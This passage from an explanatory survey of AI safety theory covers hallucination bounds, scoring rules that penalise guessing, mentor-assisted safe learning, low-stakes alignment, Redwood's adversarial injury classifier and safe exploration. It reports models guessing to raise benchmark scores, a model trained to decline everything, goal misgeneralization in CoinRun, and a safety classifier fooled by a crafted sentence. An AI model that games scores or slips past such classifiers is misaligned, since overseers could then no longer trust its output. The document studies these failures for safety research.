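Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the accepted statements occur in the model's output and in the training distribution.

The proof considers the two kinds of mistake on the test separately. Each falsehood that the model accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If the true statements that the model rejects make up a share b of the training distribution, they make up b/2 of the test, and at least b − δ of the model's output must consist of rejected statements. At most |V|/|E| of the output can be rejected statements that are true, since there are at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The other rejected statements in the output are false. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

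For example, suppose the training distribution mentions 1,000 people equally often, always with the right birthday, and a model has learned 800 of the birthdays. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each possible birthday statement about these people then has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000. The model therefore rejects all of these statements, including the 200 true ones, which gives it an error rate of 10% on the test. The bound is therefore 20% − 1/364, or 19.7%, and the model's actual rate of false birthdays is 19.9%.

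The model could avoid these errors by repeating only the 800 birthdays it has learned. They would then make up all of its output but only 80% of the training distribution, so δ would be 20% and the bound would drop below zero. Pretraining discourages this because, whenever δ isn't zero, making the accepted statements slightly more or less likely would reduce the standard training loss. A well-trained model therefore ends up with a small δ.

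Later training can make a model less calibrated, so Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. Their counterexample to stronger claims is a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

### Facts that appear once

The reduction generalizes an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala (2023). In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, they studied "arbitrary" facts, which no rule can predict, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday and where. They linked the hallucination rate to the share of the training data made up of facts that appear exactly once.

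The link comes from an estimator by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Remove one example at random from the data. It is new relative to the rest exactly when it appeared once. The share of such singletons therefore estimates the chance that the next fact will be one the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to answers of "I don't know". With N training examples and at least k wrong answers to each question, they show that with 99% probability

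(rate of false output) ≥ (singleton rate) − 2/k − (35 + 6·log N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, k is 364. If 20% of 100 million examples are singletons, a calibrated model gives false answers at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples and the same share of singletons, the third term is about 0.9, so the theorem's lower bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

The result doesn't explain some notorious errors, such as invented book and article titles. Kalai and Vempala point out that real titles tend to appear many times in training data, on publishers' sites, CVs and reference lists, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent new ones. The bound also doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to poor models. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 each time, while DeepSeek's reasoning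 model R1 spelled the word out and counted one. Attributing these errors to poor models is reasonable, but it doesn't predict which errors a new model will make.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on the relationship. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied how often facts repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows hallucination to rise more slowly than the singleton rate here because miscalibration rose too. Small transformers fine-tuned on invented biographies showed the same trend. The coefficients varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide rather than testing it strictly.

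They also tried the remedy the theory suggests, which is to miscalibrate the model deliberately. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times at the end of fine-tuning cut hallucinations by roughly 40% in T5-Small, a model that reads its input with a separate encoder. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. The theorem's prediction held in small models, but the success of the remedy depended on the model's design, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

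Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination if the model still makes statements that were not in its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and very few are. Almost anything new that the model says is therefore false, however it distributes its probabilities. More training data doesn't help unless the model also says fewer new things. This is a strong assumption, because it means the training data gives no clue about which unseen statements are true. It is reasonable for arbitrary facts, such as strangers' birthdays, but not for systematic ones, such as sums or logical consequences. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) has since applied the original bound to scientific discovery, where this distinction also matters.

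### When to say "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers can train a model to say "I don't know" instead of giving a false birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a random birthday has an expected score of 1/365, higher than the score for declining. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave an answer with factual errors.

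They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 0 for declining. A model that is right with probability c then expects

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. So the model should answer when c is above t and decline when it is below. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points and 90% means 9. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, a slip.)

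The final version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows how much the penalty can matter. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below show the paper's results in points per 100 questions, with the penalties applied.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
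|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but any penalty above 0.08 points per wrong answer reverses the order. When told to answer every question, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead was due more to guessing than to knowledge. Under that instruction, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about 6 more right, which suggests that it had mostly been right to decline.

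The same paper tests whether a stated penalty would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point, the safeguard improved all four models' scores, raising GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. It also improved all four when the researchers applied the same penalty without stating it in the question, so the penalty alone removes the disincentive. Stating the penalty also gives the model a chance to adjust, and GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question included it.

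With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have done better by declining every question, so knowing the rule wasn't enough to make them cautious.

### Objections to the incentive argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the whole explanation. It argues that a transformer must always produce a next token and has no internal mechanism for withholding an answer, so incentives can change only the style of what it writes. However, "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and GPT-5-mini produced some form of it on most SimpleQA questions. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because declining at the right moments requires a usable signal of uncertainty, and the negative scores at high penalties suggest that current signals are unreliable or that models use them poorly.

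The scoring rule is harder to use as a training reward than the algebra suggests. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers eliminated declining. A reward that distinguished correct, wrong and declined answers restored it but lowered accuracy, and in some early training runs the model quickly learned to decline everything. *KARL*'s method tries to avoid this by taking the model's knowledge into account.

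Caution also makes a model less useful. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares two models whose answers each matched the facts 38.8% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer more often and hallucinated on 30% of questions, against 58.7% for Gemma-2-9B. But Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined to answer about half the questions. Whether that is too much depends on how much harm an error does, which a fixed penalty can't capture. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes of a lecture by Kalai, gives the example of a birthday, where a mistake is usually harmless but could be harmful if a hospital needs the date to confirm a patient's treatment.

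### What benchmark makers and laboratories changed

The clearest sign of influence is *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. It cites Kalai and colleagues for the claim that accuracy scores encourage hallucination, but credits the scoring rule to the 2024 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues that introduced SimpleQA. In 2026, Anthropic reported a "net score" with the same point values for Claude Opus 4.6. Under both rules, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. Neither rule depends on a lower bound for pretrained models.

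That makes it hard to give the theorem much credit for the change. The case for penalties needs only the short calculation above, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* traces error penalties back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* complained in 2025 that the idea wasn't new. The theorem explains why a pretrained model still has falsehoods to unlearn even when its data is clean and its predictions are good, but *AA-Omniscience* cited the other half of the paper, the observation about exams.

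OpenAI's own models don't show a clear effect either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announced the paper, reported significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5, but that model was already out, so publication can't have caused the improvement. The ideas may have reached the developers earlier, since three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quoted *AA-Omniscience* hallucination rates of 86% for the later GPT-5.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for the open model GLM-5.2. Each rate is the share of questions on which the model guessed instead of declining, out of those it failed to answer correctly. A model that answered 90% of questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a rate of 100%. GPT-5.5's rate therefore measures its tendency to guess, which evidently persisted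 in OpenAI's models after the company published the paper.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that the older benchmarks MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K still gave no credit for declining to answer in September 2026. It warns that this does the most damage when developers also train on a benchmark, because the scoring rule then becomes the reward. Companies do at least now compete on hallucination rates. Martindale (2026) covered Google's November 2026 release of Gemini 4 Carbon in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, with a headline that included both the model's benchmark result as the least likely to hallucinate and its narrow lead over Claude Opus 5.5.

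## Avoiding catastrophe by asking a mentor for help

A model asked for someone's birthday can usually answer "I don't know" without doing harm, but a surgical robot can't always put off a decision, because pausing may also injure the patient. It could instead ask a mentor, meaning a trusted supervisor, what to do. Theorists have worked out conditions under which a learner with a mentor can avoid irreversible harm while asking for help less and less often.

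The learner needs a mentor because, like the delivery robot facing two unmarked doors, it may have no way to find out that an action is fatal except by trying it. Avoiding everything new doesn't solve the problem, because an untried action might give more reward at every step. An agent that never tried it would fall further behind with every step, so its regret wouldn't be sublinear.

Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that standard algorithms designed for sublinear regret in broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, if an agent has two actions, one of them fatal, and picks between them at random in 1% of its steps, it has at least a 0.5% chance of taking the fatal action at each step and at least a 99.3% chance of taking it within 1,000 steps.

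Theorists can get respectable regret bounds by assuming there are no traps or by restarting the learner. Sometimes they instead redefine regret, comparing the learner with the best policy available from its current state. By that measure, an agent that has fallen into a trap performs perfectly from then on, since no action could do better. In work on constrained decision processes, the agent usually starts with some knowledge of what is safe.

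### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's agent learns from an advisor which actions are safe. At each step, it either acts itself or delegates to the advisor and observes the advisor's action. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must take a best long-run action with a probability above some ε. Where no action is dangerous, even an advisor who acts at random meets these conditions. Delegating every step therefore does not guarantee good performance, and the agent can end up performing better than its advisor.

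The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It draws one according to its current probability and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, the agent delegates to the advisor if any hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take that action. It also drops hypotheses that become too improbable. As long as the true hypothesis stays on the list, the agent only takes actions that the advisor might have taken, so it never enters a trap.

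If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its average regret falls tenfold and the bound on delegations rises only tenfold. But a useful regret bound can require planning very far ahead. With ten hypotheses, five actions, an advisor with ε = 0.1, and a value of 1 for the parameter that measures the harm from recoverable mistakes, the regret bound falls below 0.1 only when the agent plans about 700 billion steps ahead, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The result also requires a finite number of states.

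### Respecting precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the finite list with any countable set of world-models, including all computable ones. The agent takes models in order of plausibility until they cover a share β of its belief. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case across those models. Cohen and Hutter later used a similar idea in the pessimistic imitator.

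To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, the agent samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, then calculates how well the mentor would do under those models. It asks for help if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Suppose such an agent runs a dam, and nobody has ever opened both spillways at once. One of its world-models agrees with the true model until both spillways open, then predicts zero reward forever. Past observations fit this model as well as they fit the true one. If β is high enough to keep it, opening both spillways has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor, without its designers having had to describe the danger.

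The same argument works for any event that the agent's models can detect. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the prior weight of the true model and c is the weight of the "zero afterwards" model relative to it. If describing the event takes 20 extra bits, c might be about one in a million. With w = 1%, a 99% guarantee then requires the agent to consider all but one ten-billionth of its belief. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act first for a while would raise w and ease this requirement.

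The guarantee covers good events as well as bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic agent won't try a new medicine until the mentor has. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to decide between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes, and the agent is intractable to compute unless its set of models is very simple.

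### Survival as a product

Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference altogether. In their model, the payoff μₜ(x, a) is the probability of getting through round t without a catastrophe if the agent takes action a in situation x. The chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of the payoffs, so they define regret as

∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, aₜ)

where m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x. If the mentor survives each round with probability 99.999% and the agent with probability 99.9%, they survive 1,000 rounds with probabilities of 99% and 37%. The agent's regret is 0.62, although its average round looks nearly as safe as the mentor's.

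The agent never observes a payoff. This is realistic, because a driver who gets through a junction safely doesn't learn whether the risk was 1% or 10%. All the agent's information comes from asking the mentor, who answers with an action. The aim is for both total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

To act without asking, the agent has to apply what it learned in one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that permits this local generalization:

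|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

The left side is the change in survival probability when the agent, in situation x, takes the action the mentor would take in x′. The right side is the distance between the two situations times a constant L. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a similar spot of 3.1 mm. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description that recorded only size could break the assumption, but a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent only needs to measure how far the present situation is from relevant earlier ones, and doesn't need to know L or the description.

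An assumption like this is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid all mistakes, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even in settings where ordinary online learning works well.

### Mentors too complicated to learn from

Local generalization alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe while rarely asking for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an algorithm asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to survive and the agent almost certainly does not.

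The proof represents situations as numbers from 0 to 1 and divides that range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, independently of which action is safe in the other sections. The unsafe action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle.

Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It never asks in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, and the average risk is half that. The agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

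With only 1,000 sections, the agent could have asked about each of them, and with a million, its mistakes would be so mild that it would have at least a 61% chance of surviving. The proof therefore chooses a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of rounds. As the rounds increase, the mentor's policy gets more complicated without limit.

The positive theorem rules out such mentors by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is simple by one of two measures. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible pattern of yes-or-no choices matches some policy in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right and the adversary chooses each situation after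 seeing the learner's earlier guesses.

The set of all rules of the form "keep the patient in hospital if the risk score is above some cut-off" has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can keep choosing a score in the middle of the remaining range and declare each guess wrong.

The theorem holds for any situations the adversary picks if the Littlestone dimension is finite. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are σ-smooth, meaning that no set of them is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. Smoothness stops the adversary from homing in on the exact cut-off. A quantilizer limits its own actions with the same kind of cap.

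### The algorithm on a hospital ward

Suppose an assistant decides whether to send patients home, and its mentor is a doctor who keeps everyone with a risk score above 0.6. The assistant considers nine cut-offs, from 0.1 to 0.9, and gives them equal weight at first. For each patient it proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a cut-off at random, in proportion to the weights, and see which action it proposes.
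2. Find the nearest stored case in which the doctor chose that same action.
3. If that case is more than 0.05 away, or there is none, ask the doctor, follow the answer and store it. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The assistant also asks the doctor at random moments and lowers the weight of every cut-off that conflicts with the answer. The first five patients might go like this.

| Risk score | Proposal | Nearest matching case | Result |
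|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Home | None | Asks; the doctor says home |
| 0.33 | Home | 0.30 | Sends the patient home |
| 0.80 | Keep | None | Asks; the doctor says keep |
| 0.58 | Keep | 0.80 | Asks; the doctor says home |
| 0.62 | Home | 0.58 | Sends the patient home, wrongly |

The last decision is a mistake, but the patient closely resembles one whom the doctor did send home. Local generalization limits the extra risk to 0.04 times L, or 0.4 percentage points if L is 0.1. If the assistant later asks about a patient with a score of 0.65, the doctor says to keep the patient. The assistant then gives less weight to cut-offs of 0.7 and above, making it less likely to repeat the mistake.

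The weights limit how many mistakes the assistant makes, and the distance check limits the loss from each. When a single number describes each situation, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a run of a million rounds involves about 100 mistakes that each lose at most L/10,000, for a total loss of at most L/100. The assistant asks for help in about 100,000 rounds, or 10%. A run of a billion rounds involves about 1,000 mistakes, but the total loss is at most L/1,000 because the assistant uses a stricter distance check from the start. It asks in about 3% of rounds. Total regret is therefore smaller for longer planned runs, although it never falls during a run.

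### From survival to reward

An agent that only has to survive might do so without accomplishing anything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, where an action may permanently cut the agent off from good states. It compares the total reward that the agent and the mentor would each earn from the same starting point, so if the agent ruins itself at the first step, everything the mentor goes on to earn counts against it.

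The proof is a chain of reductions. The first turns a standard online learner, which gets feedback every round, into one that gets feedback only when it asks. Adding the distance check makes this learner safe. The last reduction shows that the safe algorithm, without further changes, earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

Since the agent never sees payoffs, it behaves the same way whatever the true payoff function is, so its safety guarantee holds for all permitted payoff functions at once. Plaut and colleagues choose payoff functions that represent the probabilities of moving between states, so the guarantee implies that the agent reaches any given set of good states nearly as often as the mentor would. Over T rounds, the shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on total regret in the survival model. If that bound is 0.01 over a million rounds, the shortfall is at most about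 10,000 points out of a possible million.

| | Kosoy's agent | Pessimistic agent | Plaut's agent, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Finitely many | No limit | Infinitely many, with distances |
| Prior knowledge | Finite list containing the truth | Countable list containing the truth | Class containing the mentor's policy |
| Reward | Nearly the best possible | At least the mentor's, eventually | Nearly the mentor's |
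| Main obstacle | Small worlds only | Intractable computation | Many questions in complex worlds |

The obstacle in the last column is severe. If n numbers describe each situation, the share of rounds spent asking falls only as T^(−1/(2n+2)), again leaving out constants. Over a million rounds, that is 3% for n = 1, 53% for n = 10 and 93% for n = 100. With n = 10, reducing the share to 10% would take 10^22 rounds. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is "not ready for practical usage". They suggest starting with a set of recorded examples, so that the agent doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

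### Whether networks know when to ask

The algorithm also needs exact distances between situations. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. For a deep network, the obvious substitute is to measure distance or uncertainty within the network.

The video game CoinRun is a good test. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, the agent may learn to run right rather than seek the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Training on more levels with randomly placed coins made this failure less common.

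Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help and compared several rules for when to ask. Asking consistently improved performance, but rules based on the agent's internal state made it ask only after it had gone wrong. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all.

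This is a serious problem for the theory. If two levels differ only in where the coin is, and the network's description leaves out the coin, the distance between them is zero. The mentor would still act differently in them, so no value of L satisfies the inequality. Missing a coin is harmless, but a network trained to drive could likewise ignore a rare hazard because the hazard never affected its reward in training.

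Language models' probabilities are a better warning of mistakes, at least on exam questions. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen answer, then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by chance.

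| Model | Questions answered correctly | Right answer had the higher probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. But the more accurate models' probabilities better separated right answers from wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and the measure in the last column. Twenty labelled questions were enough to choose a useful cut-off below which a model should decline to answer. Declining substantially improved scores when a wrong answer lost 1 or 2 points.

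These models are now old, and the correlation suggests that newer ones should do better. However, the negative scores under high penalties showed that even GPT-5 and its rivals answered too often when they were likely to be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo gave a wrong answer the higher probability in about one pair out of seven, so it was far from the perfect detector that the theorem requires. Exam questions are also an easy test, because a model may be most overconfident in situations unlike anything in its training.

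Asking or declining has another drawback in training. UK AISI notes that if a model declines the hardest cases, the data its overseers learn from won't include its answers to them. One open problem it lists is how to let a model decline while its overseers still learn as much as possible and total regret stays bounded.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano dealt with rare disasters by separating them from the rest of alignment. In *low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behavior over long periods matters. Developers can then keep retraining the system on the decisions it faces. It may behave badly for a while when circumstances change, but the damage stays small.

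The formal goal is for total utility over T decisions to come within the order of

ρ·k·√T

of what an aligned model would achieve. Here ρ is the most that a single decision can matter, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from the latest data. If the worst answer costs $1 and k is 100, the expression comes to $1 million over 100 million answers, or one cent each. If the worst answer costs $1 billion, the expression is a billion times larger and the guarantee is worthless.

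This is a regret bound from online learning, as Christiano says in the post. Theorists can prove such bounds for a standard training method when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). The loss isn't convex for neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them anyway. A low-stakes world could still go badly if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, because conditions could deteriorate through thousands of small decisions.

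This work draws directly on learning theory. Christiano completed a PhD in the field in 2017, then worked at OpenAI, where his work included running the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). The definition of the easier half of the problem comes from learning theory, but Christiano did not precisely formulate the other half, handling catastrophes.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Christiano also proposed an experiment on that other half, and the nonprofit Redwood Research ran it. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) assume that people can recognize a catastrophe but can't check every output after deployment. They might be able to examine tens of thousands of outputs in training, but not hundreds of millions in use. The researchers therefore paid people to find the model's failures before deployment and trained it on them, instead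 of having it ask for help when it meets something strange.

The "catastrophe" was a story continuation in which a character gets hurt. A language model wrote the next sentence of a story, and a classifier with 304 million parameters blocked any sentence it labeled as describing an injury. Contractors wrote sentences that described an injury but that the classifier labeled safe, at first unaided and later with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. GPT-3 paraphrased some of these sentences to produce more examples. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the classifier after each round.

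The trained classifier was harder to fool. The average time to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where the original classifier missed two of 2,447 injurious examples and the later versions missed two or three.

Most of the reliability came from a very strict threshold. The classifier blocked anything it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury, including roughly a quarter of harmless examples. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the system could write another sentence, but an agent in the middle of an operation may not have a harmless alternative. The test was also too small to establish high reliability, since two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

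A few months later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research judged that the work had fallen "well short" of its aim and that the first announcement had been too positive. A researcher took only about 40 minutes to construct a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, yet the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. Redwood also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the contractors' style.

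Redwood did not regard this as proof that adversarial training fails. It blamed small models, infrequent retraining and its own instructions to the contractors, which had led them to write mostly borderline cases. It also thought the task was badly chosen, because a classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence. The disasters that worried Redwood, such as hacking a data center, require skill, and a capable model could avoid them by not attempting them. The team moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check.

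Later work supports part of this diagnosis. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) found that robustness clearly improved with size in adversarially trained models, but improved little in models fine-tuned only on ordinary data. UK AISI still lists single catastrophic errors as an open problem. It suggests, among other things, applying methods like online training to the actions a system is considering before it takes any.

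### Agents that ask for confirmation

Many current agents that operate a computer stop for approval before they send a message, spend money or delete a file. This practice probably owes nothing to these theorems, although it resembles what they describe. Kosoy credits the "ask for help" setting to work by Clouse in 1997, and software asked people to confirm deletions long before that. Confirmation rules usually depend on the type of action, whereas the learner in the theorems asks when a situation is unlike those its mentor has dealt with. A fixed rule would miss an action that seems routine and is dangerous only because the circumstances are new.

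The person's role also differs. In the theorems, the mentor chooses the action, whereas a person answering a confirmation prompt judges an action the agent has already chosen. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never produce one unaided. An engineer who would never write a script that erases the backups might still approve a long script in which a single line erases them.

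## Safe exploration under constraints

A learner with no mentor to consult can still explore safely if its designers give it a safe starting point and a way to measure harm. Two formalisms describe this kind of learning by trial. In a safe bandit, the learner must keep every reward, or the running total of its rewards, above a set minimum. In a constrained Markov decision process, the learner acts over many steps and must keep its average harm below a set limit. Eitan Altman's book on constrained Markov decision processes appeared in 1999. Early work on safe bandits and on training neural networks under constraints followed between 2015 and 2019, mostly for medical devices, websites and robots.

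### Expanding a known safe set

Doctors who treat spinal injuries with electrical stimulation have to choose among many settings, some of them painful. Similar settings tend to have similar effects, so a doctor can begin with a safe one and work outward. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) formalizes this approach in an algorithm called SafeOpt.

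Let f(x) be the unknown payoff of setting x, and let h be the lowest acceptable payoff. SafeOpt keeps a confidence interval for each setting, with lower bound l(x) and upper bound u(x). It gets these from a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions that gives a prediction and a margin of error at every point. It also assumes that f changes by at most L per unit of distance, much as Plaut and colleagues do for their mentor's advice. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x in the safe set satisfies

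l(x) − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ h

In an invented example, a stimulator has settings from 1 to 20, and a setting is safe if the response is at least 2. The response changes by at most 1 between neighboring settings (L = 1), and the only setting the doctor knows to be safe is 5.

| Setting tested | Confidence interval | Steps certified either side | Safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 to 5 | 2 | 3 to 7 |
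| 7 | 5 to 6 | 3 | 3 to 10 |
| 10 | 3 to 4 | 1 | 3 to 11 |
| 11 | 2 to 3 | 0 | 3 to 11 |

More trials at 11 might narrow its interval to between 2.4 and 2.6, but certifying 12 would require a lower bound of 3. If the response dips to 1.8 at 12 and then climbs to 9 at 20, the learner never finds the best setting. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm could use this information to show that such a setting is safe, so they compare SafeOpt with the best setting it can reach safely.

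Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best and settings near the edge whose results might show that others are safe. It tests whichever has the widest confidence interval. A simpler rule that always tested the most promising safe setting sometimes got stuck, because it skipped mediocre settings at the edge that would have shown better ones to be safe.

The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a setting within ε of the best reachable one. This requires each interval to extend √β standard deviations either side of the prediction, where

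β = 2B + 300·γ·log³(t/δ)

Here t is the number of trials, B limits how complicated f can be, and γ measures how much t trials could reveal about it. After 100 trials, with δ = 5% and γ only 1, the intervals extend more than 360 standard deviations each way, so wide that they would certify almost nothing. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that overly conservative bounds slow the algorithm considerably, but narrowing them to speed it up means giving up the proof.

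SafeOpt was tested on existing data, including 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries and a collection of film ratings. It very rarely chose anything below the safety threshold, whereas a standard bandit algorithm soon did. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied a modified version to small drones, starting from controller settings that were already safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to several safety limits at once, and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) builds on that version for communication networks. These problems involve a few adjustable numbers (four in the spinal data), so they are very different from training a neural network with billions of weights.

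### Saving up for experiments

SafeOpt protects each trial. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, protect a running total instead. They imagine a company that wants to try new website designs but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. If the usual design earns μ₀ per visitor on average, the company's budget after t visitors is

Zₜ = Σₛ μ(aₛ) − (1 − α)·t·μ₀

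where α is the tolerated loss and aₛ is the design that visitor s saw. The budget must never fall below zero.

Suppose the usual design earns 50 cents per visitor and α is 10%. Each visitor who sees it adds 5 cents to the budget. A new design might earn nothing, which would use 45 cents of the budget, so the company has to show the usual design to nine visitors before its first experiment. If later trials establish that the new design earns at least 40 cents, another trial costs at most 5 cents. If they establish that it earns more than 45 cents, further trials cost nothing. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, also revalues past trials at the latest lower bound on the design's earnings, so when that bound rises, some of the budget already spent is restored.

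The obvious alternative is to build up enough reward to cover the whole experiment before starting it. In this example, that makes the upper bound on regret 20 times larger. Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it, and that no algorithm can avoid some extra regret.

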